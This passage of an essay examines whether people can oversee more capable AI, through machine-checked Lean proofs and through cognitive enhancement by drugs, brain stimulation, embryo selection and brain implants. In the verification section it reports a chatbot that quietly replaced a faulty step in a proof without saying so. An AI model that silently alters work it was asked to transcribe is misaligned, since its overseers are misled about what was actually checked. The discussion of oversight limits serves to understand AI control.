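Mathematical proofs have the same property on a far larger scale. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten options at each step, someone looking for it faces 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but someone checking the finished proof only has to go through its 100 steps and does not need to know why anyone chose them.

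On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At two seconds a line, a person would need about 13 months without sleep to read it. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read it all.

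Nobody has to read Alpöge's proof to find out whether it is correct, because Lean checks proofs with a small program called a kernel, which rejects any step that breaks the rules. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running several independently written kernels on the proof. One finished in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a machine doing 64 computations in parallel, and another in just under 28 minutes. The next day, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

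The kernel is much less capable than Claude. It cannot find an interesting proof or understand what prime numbers are used for, but it can catch Claude's mistakes because it applies the same rules to every proof, however clever the author is. In the model of the builder, a good kernel keeps *p* close to 1 even when the capability gap is enormous.

The same progress that widened the gap between mathematicians and AI has also made it practical to demand proofs that a machine can check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

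A kernel can have faults too. In July 2026 a false proof made with AI assistance passed both Lean's official kernel and an out-of-date version of an independent one, as Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped develop this kind of software, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that the main one missed. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel that Lean's developers have since added, which has a mathematical proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. People still have to trust something, but it is far smaller than 17 million lines.

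### What a checker cannot settle

A kernel shows that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what people meant. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy, because the formal statement is one line long and experts had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

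Other statements are harder to judge. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Buzzard's version also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A true statement that differs from the intended theorem is more dangerous, because someone might be able to prove it.

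Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In his version, 3 and 3 counted as an answer for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it proved what he had written.

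Some statements are also very long. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result.

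A computer-checked proof can be correct even when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to write that argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The chatbot produced a correct proof by replacing the wrong factorisation with the right one, without saying so. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, though they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. A person who reads an AI system's explanation may therefore be reading an argument that Lean never checked.

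Checking a proof also doesn't produce understanding. Buzzard told The Register, in remarks that McBurnett quotes, that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can do without that insight, but a society probably needs insight into a plan that will change how it lives before deciding whether to endorse it.

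Most of the advice governments want has no kernel to check it. Suppose an AI system recommends raising the retirement age to 70. Officials can check its arithmetic and sources, but they have no fixed rules for determining whether labourers will be fit to work that long, whether voters will accept the change, or whether it is fair. The results will take decades to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened without the change. Officials could write a formal definition of a fair pension system and ask for a proof, but they would face Buzzard's difficulty without an agreed definition to compare theirs with.

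Many tasks lie between these extremes. People can judge weather forecasts by waiting a day, and surgeons by how their earlier patients fared. A good record is useful evidence when mistakes show up quickly and do limited damage, but much weaker evidence about a one-time decision that cannot be undone.

### What remains of the premise

The parity premise is false as a general rule. People can control a more intelligent agent when they can check its work, or have others check it, before bad work does irreparable damage. They lose control over a kind of work when AI does it faster than they can check it, or when they cannot tell good results from bad ones even with plenty of time.

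Wiener's main concern was speed, which can be a problem even when each check is simple. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and an official needs five minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would occupy about 83 officials at once. Making the officials more intelligent would reduce that number only to the extent that it made them faster. Someone who read Lean twice as fast would still need more than six months to read Alpöge's proof, so in mathematics a kernel helps people keep control more than any likely improvement in human minds would.

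Something close to the parity premise still holds for strategy, policy and advice. Rival advisers can point out each other's mistakes, but a minister still has to recognise which of them is right, and that becomes harder as their arguments move beyond what she can follow. More intelligent people might cope with a wider gap in intelligence between themselves and their advisers. They would also be better at noticing when a formal statement is not quite what they meant.

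## Enhancing the brain with drugs, stimulation and genes

How well enhancement could help people judge advice from AI depends on how much it can raise their abilities. Researchers have tried drugs and electrical or magnetic stimulation, and companies now sell embryo selection based on predicted intelligence. Some advocates also hope to edit genes.

### What counts as enhancement

Cognitive enhancement here means an intervention that raises a person's ability to learn, remember, reason or decide above what it would otherwise be. Many writers define it more narrowly, as taking someone beyond the norm, and call restoring health therapy. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, test the narrower definition on a patient whose natural ability was two standard deviations above average until a neurological disease lowered it by one. In IQ terms, she fell from 130 to 115,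 and a cure would return her to 130.

If the norm is the population average, she was above it even when ill, so the cure is an enhancement, though any doctor would call it treatment. If the norm is her own healthy state, the cure is therapy. But then a drug that raises someone else from a natural 70 to 85 is an enhancement, even though it leaves him far less able than she was when ill. Bostrom and Roache find it hard to see what moral difference the label makes in such cases. They think this is mainly a problem for people who would permit therapy but forbid enhancement, since only they need a clear line between the two.

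Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane drop the norm in *Well-Being and Enhancement* (2011). They count a change in someone's biology or psychology as an enhancement if it improves that person's chances of a good life in their circumstances. The patient's cure passes this test, and the change from 70 to 85 probably does too. But welfare is the wrong measure for the argument about AI. A drug that made an official much better at finding faults in an AI system's plans, but left her anxious and sleepless, might not be an enhancement on this definition, yet it would do what the argument requires.

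The definition in terms of ability counts the cure as a gain of 15 points, because the patient would otherwise have stayed at 115. Bostrom and Roache point out that this definition would cover all technology unless it is limited to internal changes, since glasses, software and a personal assistant also let people do more. Drugs, stimulation and genetic changes are internal on any reasonable reading.

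### Drugs

Students and office workers who want a "smart drug" mostly take stimulants that doctors prescribe for other purposes. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy awake.

Nerve cells signal to each other partly by releasing dopamine and noradrenaline, which they then reabsorb. Methylphenidate blocks the protein that reabsorbs dopamine, leaving more of it between the cells, and has a similar but weaker effect on noradrenaline. Modafinil also slows dopamine reabsorption, but it affects several other signalling chemicals, and pharmacologists understand it less well. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, an overview of these drugs, explains that too little dopamine makes it hard to concentrate, while too much can cause impulsive behaviour, paranoid thoughts and poorer control over one's own thinking. A healthy person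 whose dopamine level is already about right therefore has less to gain than a patient.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, find small effects in healthy people. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, an early one by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function (skills such as planning and resisting distraction). *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), by Carl Roberts and colleagues, pooled more trials and found an average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil, and none for dextroamphetamine, another stimulant. Methylphenidate's largest benefits were in recall and sustained attention, at a little over 0.4.

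If those averages carried over to IQ, they would amount to about three points and two points, and only for the hours that a dose lasts. It is doubtful that they carry over, because most of the tests measure a narrow skill, such as remembering a list of words, and someone who remembers more words may not be better at judging a complicated plan.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a harder task in *Not so smart?*. They showed volunteers items, each with a weight and a value, and asked them to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. No simple rule solves every such puzzle, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra item. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew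 which was which.

Participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on the drugs they worked harder and packed slightly less value into the knapsack on average. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved more items in and out, and gained less from each move. Bowman and colleagues traced this to the start of each attempt, when people on the drugs filled their first knapsack more haphazardly.

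Participants whose moves were better than average on the placebo were usually worse than average on each of the drugs, and those who had been below average moved above it. This result counts against giving stimulants to the experts who supervise AI, since they presumably already reason well. The experiment was small and tested single doses on one kind of puzzle. Methylphenidate and modafinil also had a drawback in a trial with tournament chess players by Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017), because players who took them thought for longer and lost more games on time. When the researchers left those games out, though, the drugs seemed to improve play.

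### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation, a device passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. The current may change how readily nerve cells fire, but it is too weak to make them fire. A related method uses alternating current, which researchers try to match to the brain's own rhythms. Transcranial magnetic stimulation is stronger, using a coil held against the head to produce brief magnetic pulses that induce currents in the brain and make cells fire.

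The results for direct current are discouraging. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Other researchers criticised how they had combined the studies, but nobody has since shown a large general benefit. Magnetic stimulation during a task looks worse. Lysianne Beynel and colleagues (2019) combined 126 studies and found that pulses at 10 or 20 per second made people less accurate at tasks involving attention, language, memory and other abilities, and that no frequency improved performance. Many of the experimenters had wanted to disrupt a brain region to learn what it does, so the results are better evidence about stimulation during a task than about courses of treatment designed to help.

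Alternating current has the best evidence. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) pooled 102 studies with nearly 2,900 participants, including older people and psychiatric patients, and found modest to moderate improvements. In an earlier experiment, Grover's group stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days, and their recall of word lists was still better a month later. Restoring some of an older person's lost memory is a success, and it counts as enhancement under the definition above, but it is little evidence of whether stimulation could take a capable researcher beyond her best.

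### How embryo selection works

Genetic tests on embryos began with conditions that have a single clear cause. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which results from a specific mutation in one gene. By contrast, thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They calculate a polygenic score by counting how many copies of each variant someone has, multiplying each count by the variant's estimated effect, and adding up the results.

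Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produce several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, calculate its score and tell the parents which embryo scores highest. Choosing that embryo raises the expected ability of the couple's child, which is what matters for controlling AI. It does not raise any individual's intelligence, because a different embryo would have become a different person.

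The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = E(*n*) × 15 × *r* ÷ √2.

Here *n* is the number of embryos, *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. E(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

The √2 is there because embryos from the same couple are siblings. Each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so siblings vary less than strangers do. Under random mating, half of the genetic variance lies within families. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so siblings' scores have a standard deviation 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the whole population's.

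If a score correlates with IQ at 0.3, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would give a gain of about 4.9 IQ points (15 × 0.3 ÷ √2 × 1.54). That would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

The gain grows in proportion to *r* but much more slowly with the number of embryos, so going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles it. Few couples have even ten. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the usual number of viable embryos from one IVF cycle at three to eight, with a median of five. With five embryos instead of ten, the gain falls from 4.9 points to 3.7.

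### Why real gains are smaller

The correlation in the formula should reflect only the effect of a child's own genes, but most published correlations include other effects too. Parents who carry variants linked to doing well at school may also have many books at home. Their children get both the variants and the books, so a study of unrelated people attributes part of the books' effect to the variants. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that early scores also picked up genes that were merely common in well-off ethnic groups.

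Researchers can remove much of the effect of upbringing and ancestry by comparing siblings, who share both, and testing whether the one with the higher genetic score also does better on the test. If a fifth of the association came from them, the *r* of 0.3 would fall to 0.24, and the gain from ten embryos would fall from 4.9 points to 3.9.

The confounding may be stranger for intelligence. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, on the geneticist Sasha Gusev's blog, discusses an analysis of British data in which the effects of variants in children correlated at about −0.59 with the apparent effects of the same variants in their parents. The post treats this as a sign that the scores contain distortions nobody yet understands, not as evidence that variants that raise a child's score tend to lower it when only the parents carry them.

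Many embryos also never become babies. Suppose that each of the ten has an even chance of leading to a birth, and that the couple transfer them one at a time, starting with the highest score. The child then comes from the highest-scoring embryo that can lead to a birth, and usually only about five of the ten can. Among couples who have a child, the average gain drops from 4.9 points to about 3.6, and to under 3 with the correction for upbringing as well. Older couples lose more because more of their embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. Karavani and colleagues report that about 35 per cent do when the woman is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40.

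Couples who select for several traits at once gain less in each. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each is half what it would have been alone. Karavani and colleagues warn that selecting for higher intelligence could also raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because the variants linked to higher intelligence overlap with those linked to both conditions. The scores also work less well, or not at all, for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original studies.

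These gains are averages, and an individual child can differ greatly from them. Karavani and colleagues worked through an optimistic case, in which the score explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ and researchers can also predict everything else that is heritable. A child chosen from ten embryos of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below 100. They also looked at height in 28 real families with up to 20 adult children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

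### What researchers and companies predict

Estimates of the IQ gain from selecting the best of ten embryos range from 3 points to more than 11. The highest of these, 11.5 points, comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). It assumes that genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that a future genetic score would capture all of that variation. Shulman co-wrote the paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, according to MIRI's *New Paper*. The writer Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allows for how much common genetic variants can explain and gives an upper bound of 9 points.

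Karavani and colleagues used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They simulated embryos from pairs of these men's genomes and found that selecting the embryo with the highest score gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented new models that use about seven million genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's estimate of a 14.3-point difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo, which is what a couple could expect without the scores, is about 7.2 points. Nucleus tested its models on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and says that its intelligence score explained about 19 per cent of the variation.

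| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | *r* | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect future score | 50% | 0.71 | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper bound | 33% | 0.57 | 9 points |
| Nucleus, as reported by Radar Digital | 19% | 0.44 | 7.2 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper bound | 14% | 0.37 | 6 points |
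| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 0.21 | 3 points |

The formula comes close to every figure in the last column, so the disagreement is almost entirely about *r*. On his blog, Gusev takes his limit of 14 per cent from a large study of siblings and treats it as the most that a score based on common variants could ever explain. He also points out that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average, which is more than the maximum gain.

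Nucleus's 19 per cent is above that supposed limit, possibly because it was corrected for measurement error. Large genetic studies often use tests that take only a few minutes, and luck on the day makes the relationship between genes and ability look weaker than it is. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its results that reflects real differences between people. If the reliability is 0.6, a correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.46, and a limit of 14 per cent becomes 23 per cent. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability, not luck in a short test. But the result then depends on an estimate of reliability that buyers cannot easily check.

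Better data could also raise the limit. Karavani and colleagues cited a family study in which rare variants, which current scores mostly miss, accounted for more than half of the genetic influence on cognitive ability. They expected that a study of ten million people would raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 7 points. Nobody can check any of these forecasts against the adult intelligence of children selected as embryos until those children grow up.

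### Editing genes

Embryo selection can only choose among the combinations of genes that two parents happen to produce, whereas gene editing would change the DNA itself. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell's repair of the cut changes the sequence. Newer "base editors" convert one letter of DNA to another without cutting both strands.

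In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives resistance, and they had probably not reached every cell. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing patients after birth has gone much better. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved a treatment for sickle cell disease in which doctors edit a patient's blood stem cells outside the body. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using a base editor made for his particular mutation.

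Those treatments correct one gene, in blood or liver cells. Raising intelligence would take many edits, because each variant has such a small effect. If each edit added 0.2 of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. If each edit also had a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful error, more than half of the embryos would have at least one. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another embryo screening company, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

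Gene editing would also require more knowledge than embryo selection does. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant in a polygenic score may predict intelligence only because it sits near another variant that affects intelligence. Such a variant is still useful for choosing an embryo, because an embryo that has it usually has the other one too. Editing it would not change intelligence, but might change another trait.

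Embryo editing has serious known safety problems. When Michael Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) cut a gene in human embryos with CRISPR, about half of the breaks went unrepaired, and cells often lost a large part of the chromosome or all of it. Base editors avoid most such breaks but can still change the wrong letter. Edits may also reach only some of an embryo's cells, and testing a few cells cannot rule that out. Any mistake could pass to later generations. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, says the effects of embryo editing on the species are unclear.

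Some people who worry about AI would like to edit the genes of adults, because edited embryos would take decades to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), a post by two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong, proposes using viruses or fatty particles to deliver gene editors to the brain, where they would make hundreds of changes in its cells. Nobody has shown how to get an editor into most of the neurons of a living human brain, let alone make hundreds of edits in each one. Even if that worked, the plan might fail, because many of the relevant gene variants may have their effect while the brain is forming, and changing them in an adult would then be too late.

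### Repeated selection

In 2009, Shulman suggested another way past the limits of ordinary selection. A laboratory would choose the best of a group of embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* explains that this would fit several generations into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up, and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points.

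The missing step is making usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers have done this with mice and bred healthy pups from the eggs. They have made only early precursors of eggs from human cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon used a different method to make egg-like cells from human skin. About 9 per cent of those they fertilised developed for six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

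Even with that step solved, the 65 points would be a guess. Researchers estimate polygenic scores from people who exist now, and nobody knows whether the effects still add up in someone with a combination of variants that no human has ever had. A small error in the score in one round would also carry into every later round. Cells pick up mutations as they grow in a dish, and a laboratory that repeated the process five times would have to find and discard the damaged ones each time. Anomaly also wants eggs and sperm made from other cells, but for the simpler reason that a couple could then choose from many more embryos.

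### The law and the market in 2026

Americans can already buy embryo selection for intelligence. Nucleus launched its service in June 2025 for $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and advertises it with the slogan "Have your best baby". Karavani and colleagues reviewed the law in 2019 and found that the United States did not regulate the targeted use of embryo tests. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, still found federal oversight "fragmented and inadequate". They write for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative group that opposes selecting embryos at all.

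The advertising industry has acted faster than Congress. On 11 September 2026 its self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus change or withdraw some claims. Radar Digital reports that the division saw no adequate evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

Fertility doctors' organisations are mostly against the practice. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening for disease because its predictions are too uncertain (ASRM, 2025). It objected more firmly to selection for intelligence and other nonmedical traits, which it placed outside the scope of reproductive medicine. These opinions do not bind the companies, and a doctor who follows them could lose patients to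 one who does not.

Elsewhere the law distinguishes therapy from enhancement, a line Bostrom and Roache found hard to draw. Karavani and colleagues found that much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for a high risk of serious disease, and that Israel and China did not permit selection for traits. Britain permits testing only for listed conditions, which do not include intelligence. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples had got round this by asking their clinics for the embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States.

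Governments are much stricter about editing embryos. British law forbids clinics to implant an embryo with edited genes, and China made it a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would lead to a baby with edited genes. Even so, Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent inherited disease.

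## Brain–computer interfaces and the speed of human thought

Hawking wanted a direct connection between brains and computers. A brain–computer interface (BCI) provides one by reading signals from the brain or stimulating it. The best-known advocate of BCIs is Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016.

### Musk's argument

Musk thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing among eight equally likely options conveys 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right option. In general, choosing among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits. In Musk's argument, bandwidth is the number of bits exchanged per second.

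In 2024 Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that Neuralink's long-term aim was to "improve the AI human symbiosis by increasing the bandwidth of the communication". He argued that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for people to produce a few words, and that if it communicated at trillions of bits per second, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a million bits per second within five years.

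Musk repeated the argument in an interview with Chinese state television in September 2026. He said humans peak at about 100 bits per second and computers run at a trillion, according to the Chinese business news item *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (每经网, 2026). He also said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines. He conceded that today's devices are far slower than the interface he has in mind, according to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (凤凰网, 2026).

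Musk's fairly modest point about alignment is that people who can tell an AI system more about what they want have a better chance of getting it. But the argument for enhancement depends on a more ambitious claim, that an implant would let people process information fast enough to compete with AI. 凤凰网 also attributes this claim to Neuralink's plans.

### How an implant works

Noland Arbaugh, who became paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. His injury stops movement commands from reaching his muscles, but the neurons in his motor cortex still fire when he tries to move.

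A neuron fires by producing a voltage pulse, or spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Each electrode picks up spikes from neurons very close to it, and the implant counts them over short intervals. A program called a decoder then works out from the counts what the person is trying to do. In a simple decoder, the cursor's horizontal speed is a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ.

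Here *f*₁ is how far the spike count on the first electrode is above its usual level, and *w*₁ is the weight the decoder gives it. The weight is positive if nearby neurons fire more when the user tries to move right, and negative if they fire more when the user tries to move left. A second sum gives the vertical speed. Engineers find the weights by asking the user to imagine following a moving target, then choosing the values that best reproduce its path. The user then watches the cursor and corrects its errors, much as people do with a mouse. Newer decoders often replace the sums with a neural network.

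The same method can produce text. Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a typing system that shows the user an ordinary keyboard, where each letter is assigned to moving a particular finger up, down or into a curl. The user attempts the movement, the decoder identifies the letter, and a language model corrects likely mistakes. Speech implants record from the brain area that controls the lips, tongue and voice box, and convert attempted speech into words.

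### What patients can do

Neuralink said in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The US Food and Drug Administration had just let it start a pivotal trial of its implant, which remains experimental. Companies use pivotal trials to seek permission to sell a device. The trial is open to some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

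Researchers often test cursor control with a grid of squares, one of which lights up at random. The score is

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds,

where *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, someone who clicks one correct square per second and makes no mistakes scores about 9.8. In January 2026 Neuralink reported that several participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically achieve with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). One of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. He also used the implant to gesture with a robotic arm and feed himself with it.

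Some people can steer a wheelchair with their brain signals without having surgery. Luca Tonin and colleagues (2022) trained three people with severe paralysis to do this using electrodes on the scalp. The skull blurs the signals, so training took months, and one participant barely improved.

Brain–computer interfaces still produce text more slowly than people speak in ordinary conversation. Tesla North reports that Neuralink's participants have typed 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. In the study that Mass General Brigham describes, one of two participants reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. In a study by Nicholas Card and colleagues, a man with ALS used a speech implant at home on most days for almost two years. According to Nature Asia, he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, and 92 per cent of them were at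 least mostly correct. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute in a separate speech trial, which FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists as an early feasibility study running until October 2028.

These are big improvements for people who had lost the use of their hands or voice. Before his operation, Arbaugh used a screen with a stick held in his mouth. But these improvements mostly bring patients close to or level with what healthy people can already do.

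The surgery can cause bleeding or infection, and implants can also malfunction. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, many of the threads slipped out of his brain tissue. Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, though changes to the decoder restored his control of the cursor. About 400 electrodes were working in the second recipient. Musk thinks healthy people should consider an implant only after thousands of patients have used one for years with minimal risk.

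### Reading more of the brain

Neuralink's current implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the company plans to exceed 25,000 by 2028, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. More threads would give the decoder signals from more neurons, but every thread pushes brain tissue aside. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible alternative, in which surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read these neurons, and light would send signals into them.

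Merge Labs, which announced its first funding in January 2026, wants to avoid putting devices into brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound. Its founders include Sam Altman, whose 2017 essay *The Merge* predicted that humans would merge with machines. The company raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI and Bain Capital, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

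Ultrasound can reach deeper than electrodes and cover more of the brain. Existing ultrasound scanners detect neural activity indirectly, by tracking the extra blood that flows to active areas. Blood flow takes a second or more to respond, which is too slow for typing or speech. Mikhail Shapiro, another of the founders, has engineered gas-filled proteins that reflect ultrasound, and molecules like these might one day show neural activity more directly. Getting them into human neurons would probably require gene therapy, which has its own risks.

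OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will help brain–computer interfaces work out a user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". This could make an interface useful long before it can read the brain precisely, but some of its output would then be the AI's guesses.

### Ten bits per second

Faster devices will help only if people have more information to send. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that they do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

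Typing shows why the figure is so low. A very good typist manages 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second at five characters a word. English is highly predictable. After "q" the next letter is nearly always "u", and a reader who has seen "Thank you very m" can guess the rest. With enough context, each new character adds only about one bit of information, compared with 4.75 bits (log₂ 27) if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Differences in how hard she presses the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

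The limit also applies when people don't have to type or speak. In one record that Zheng and Meister discuss, a competitor memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so the competitor took in about 226 bits, or roughly 18 bits per second.

By this measure, the best implants are already close to the human limit. The man who used Card's speech implant conveyed nearly 5 bits per second at an average of 56 words per minute. If Neuralink reaches 140 words per minute, its users will convey about 12 bits per second. They convey more on the grid test than their typing would suggest because the squares light up at random, so each click conveys far more information than a letter of English.

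Other researchers get higher figures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of 17 languages in which speech carried about 39 bits per second, and estimates of 28 to 45 for reading. The figures differ partly because they allow for different amounts of context. The figure of 39 assumes that a listener predicts each syllable from only the one before it. If the listener also uses the rest of the conversation, English speech at 160 words per minute carries about 13 bits per second.

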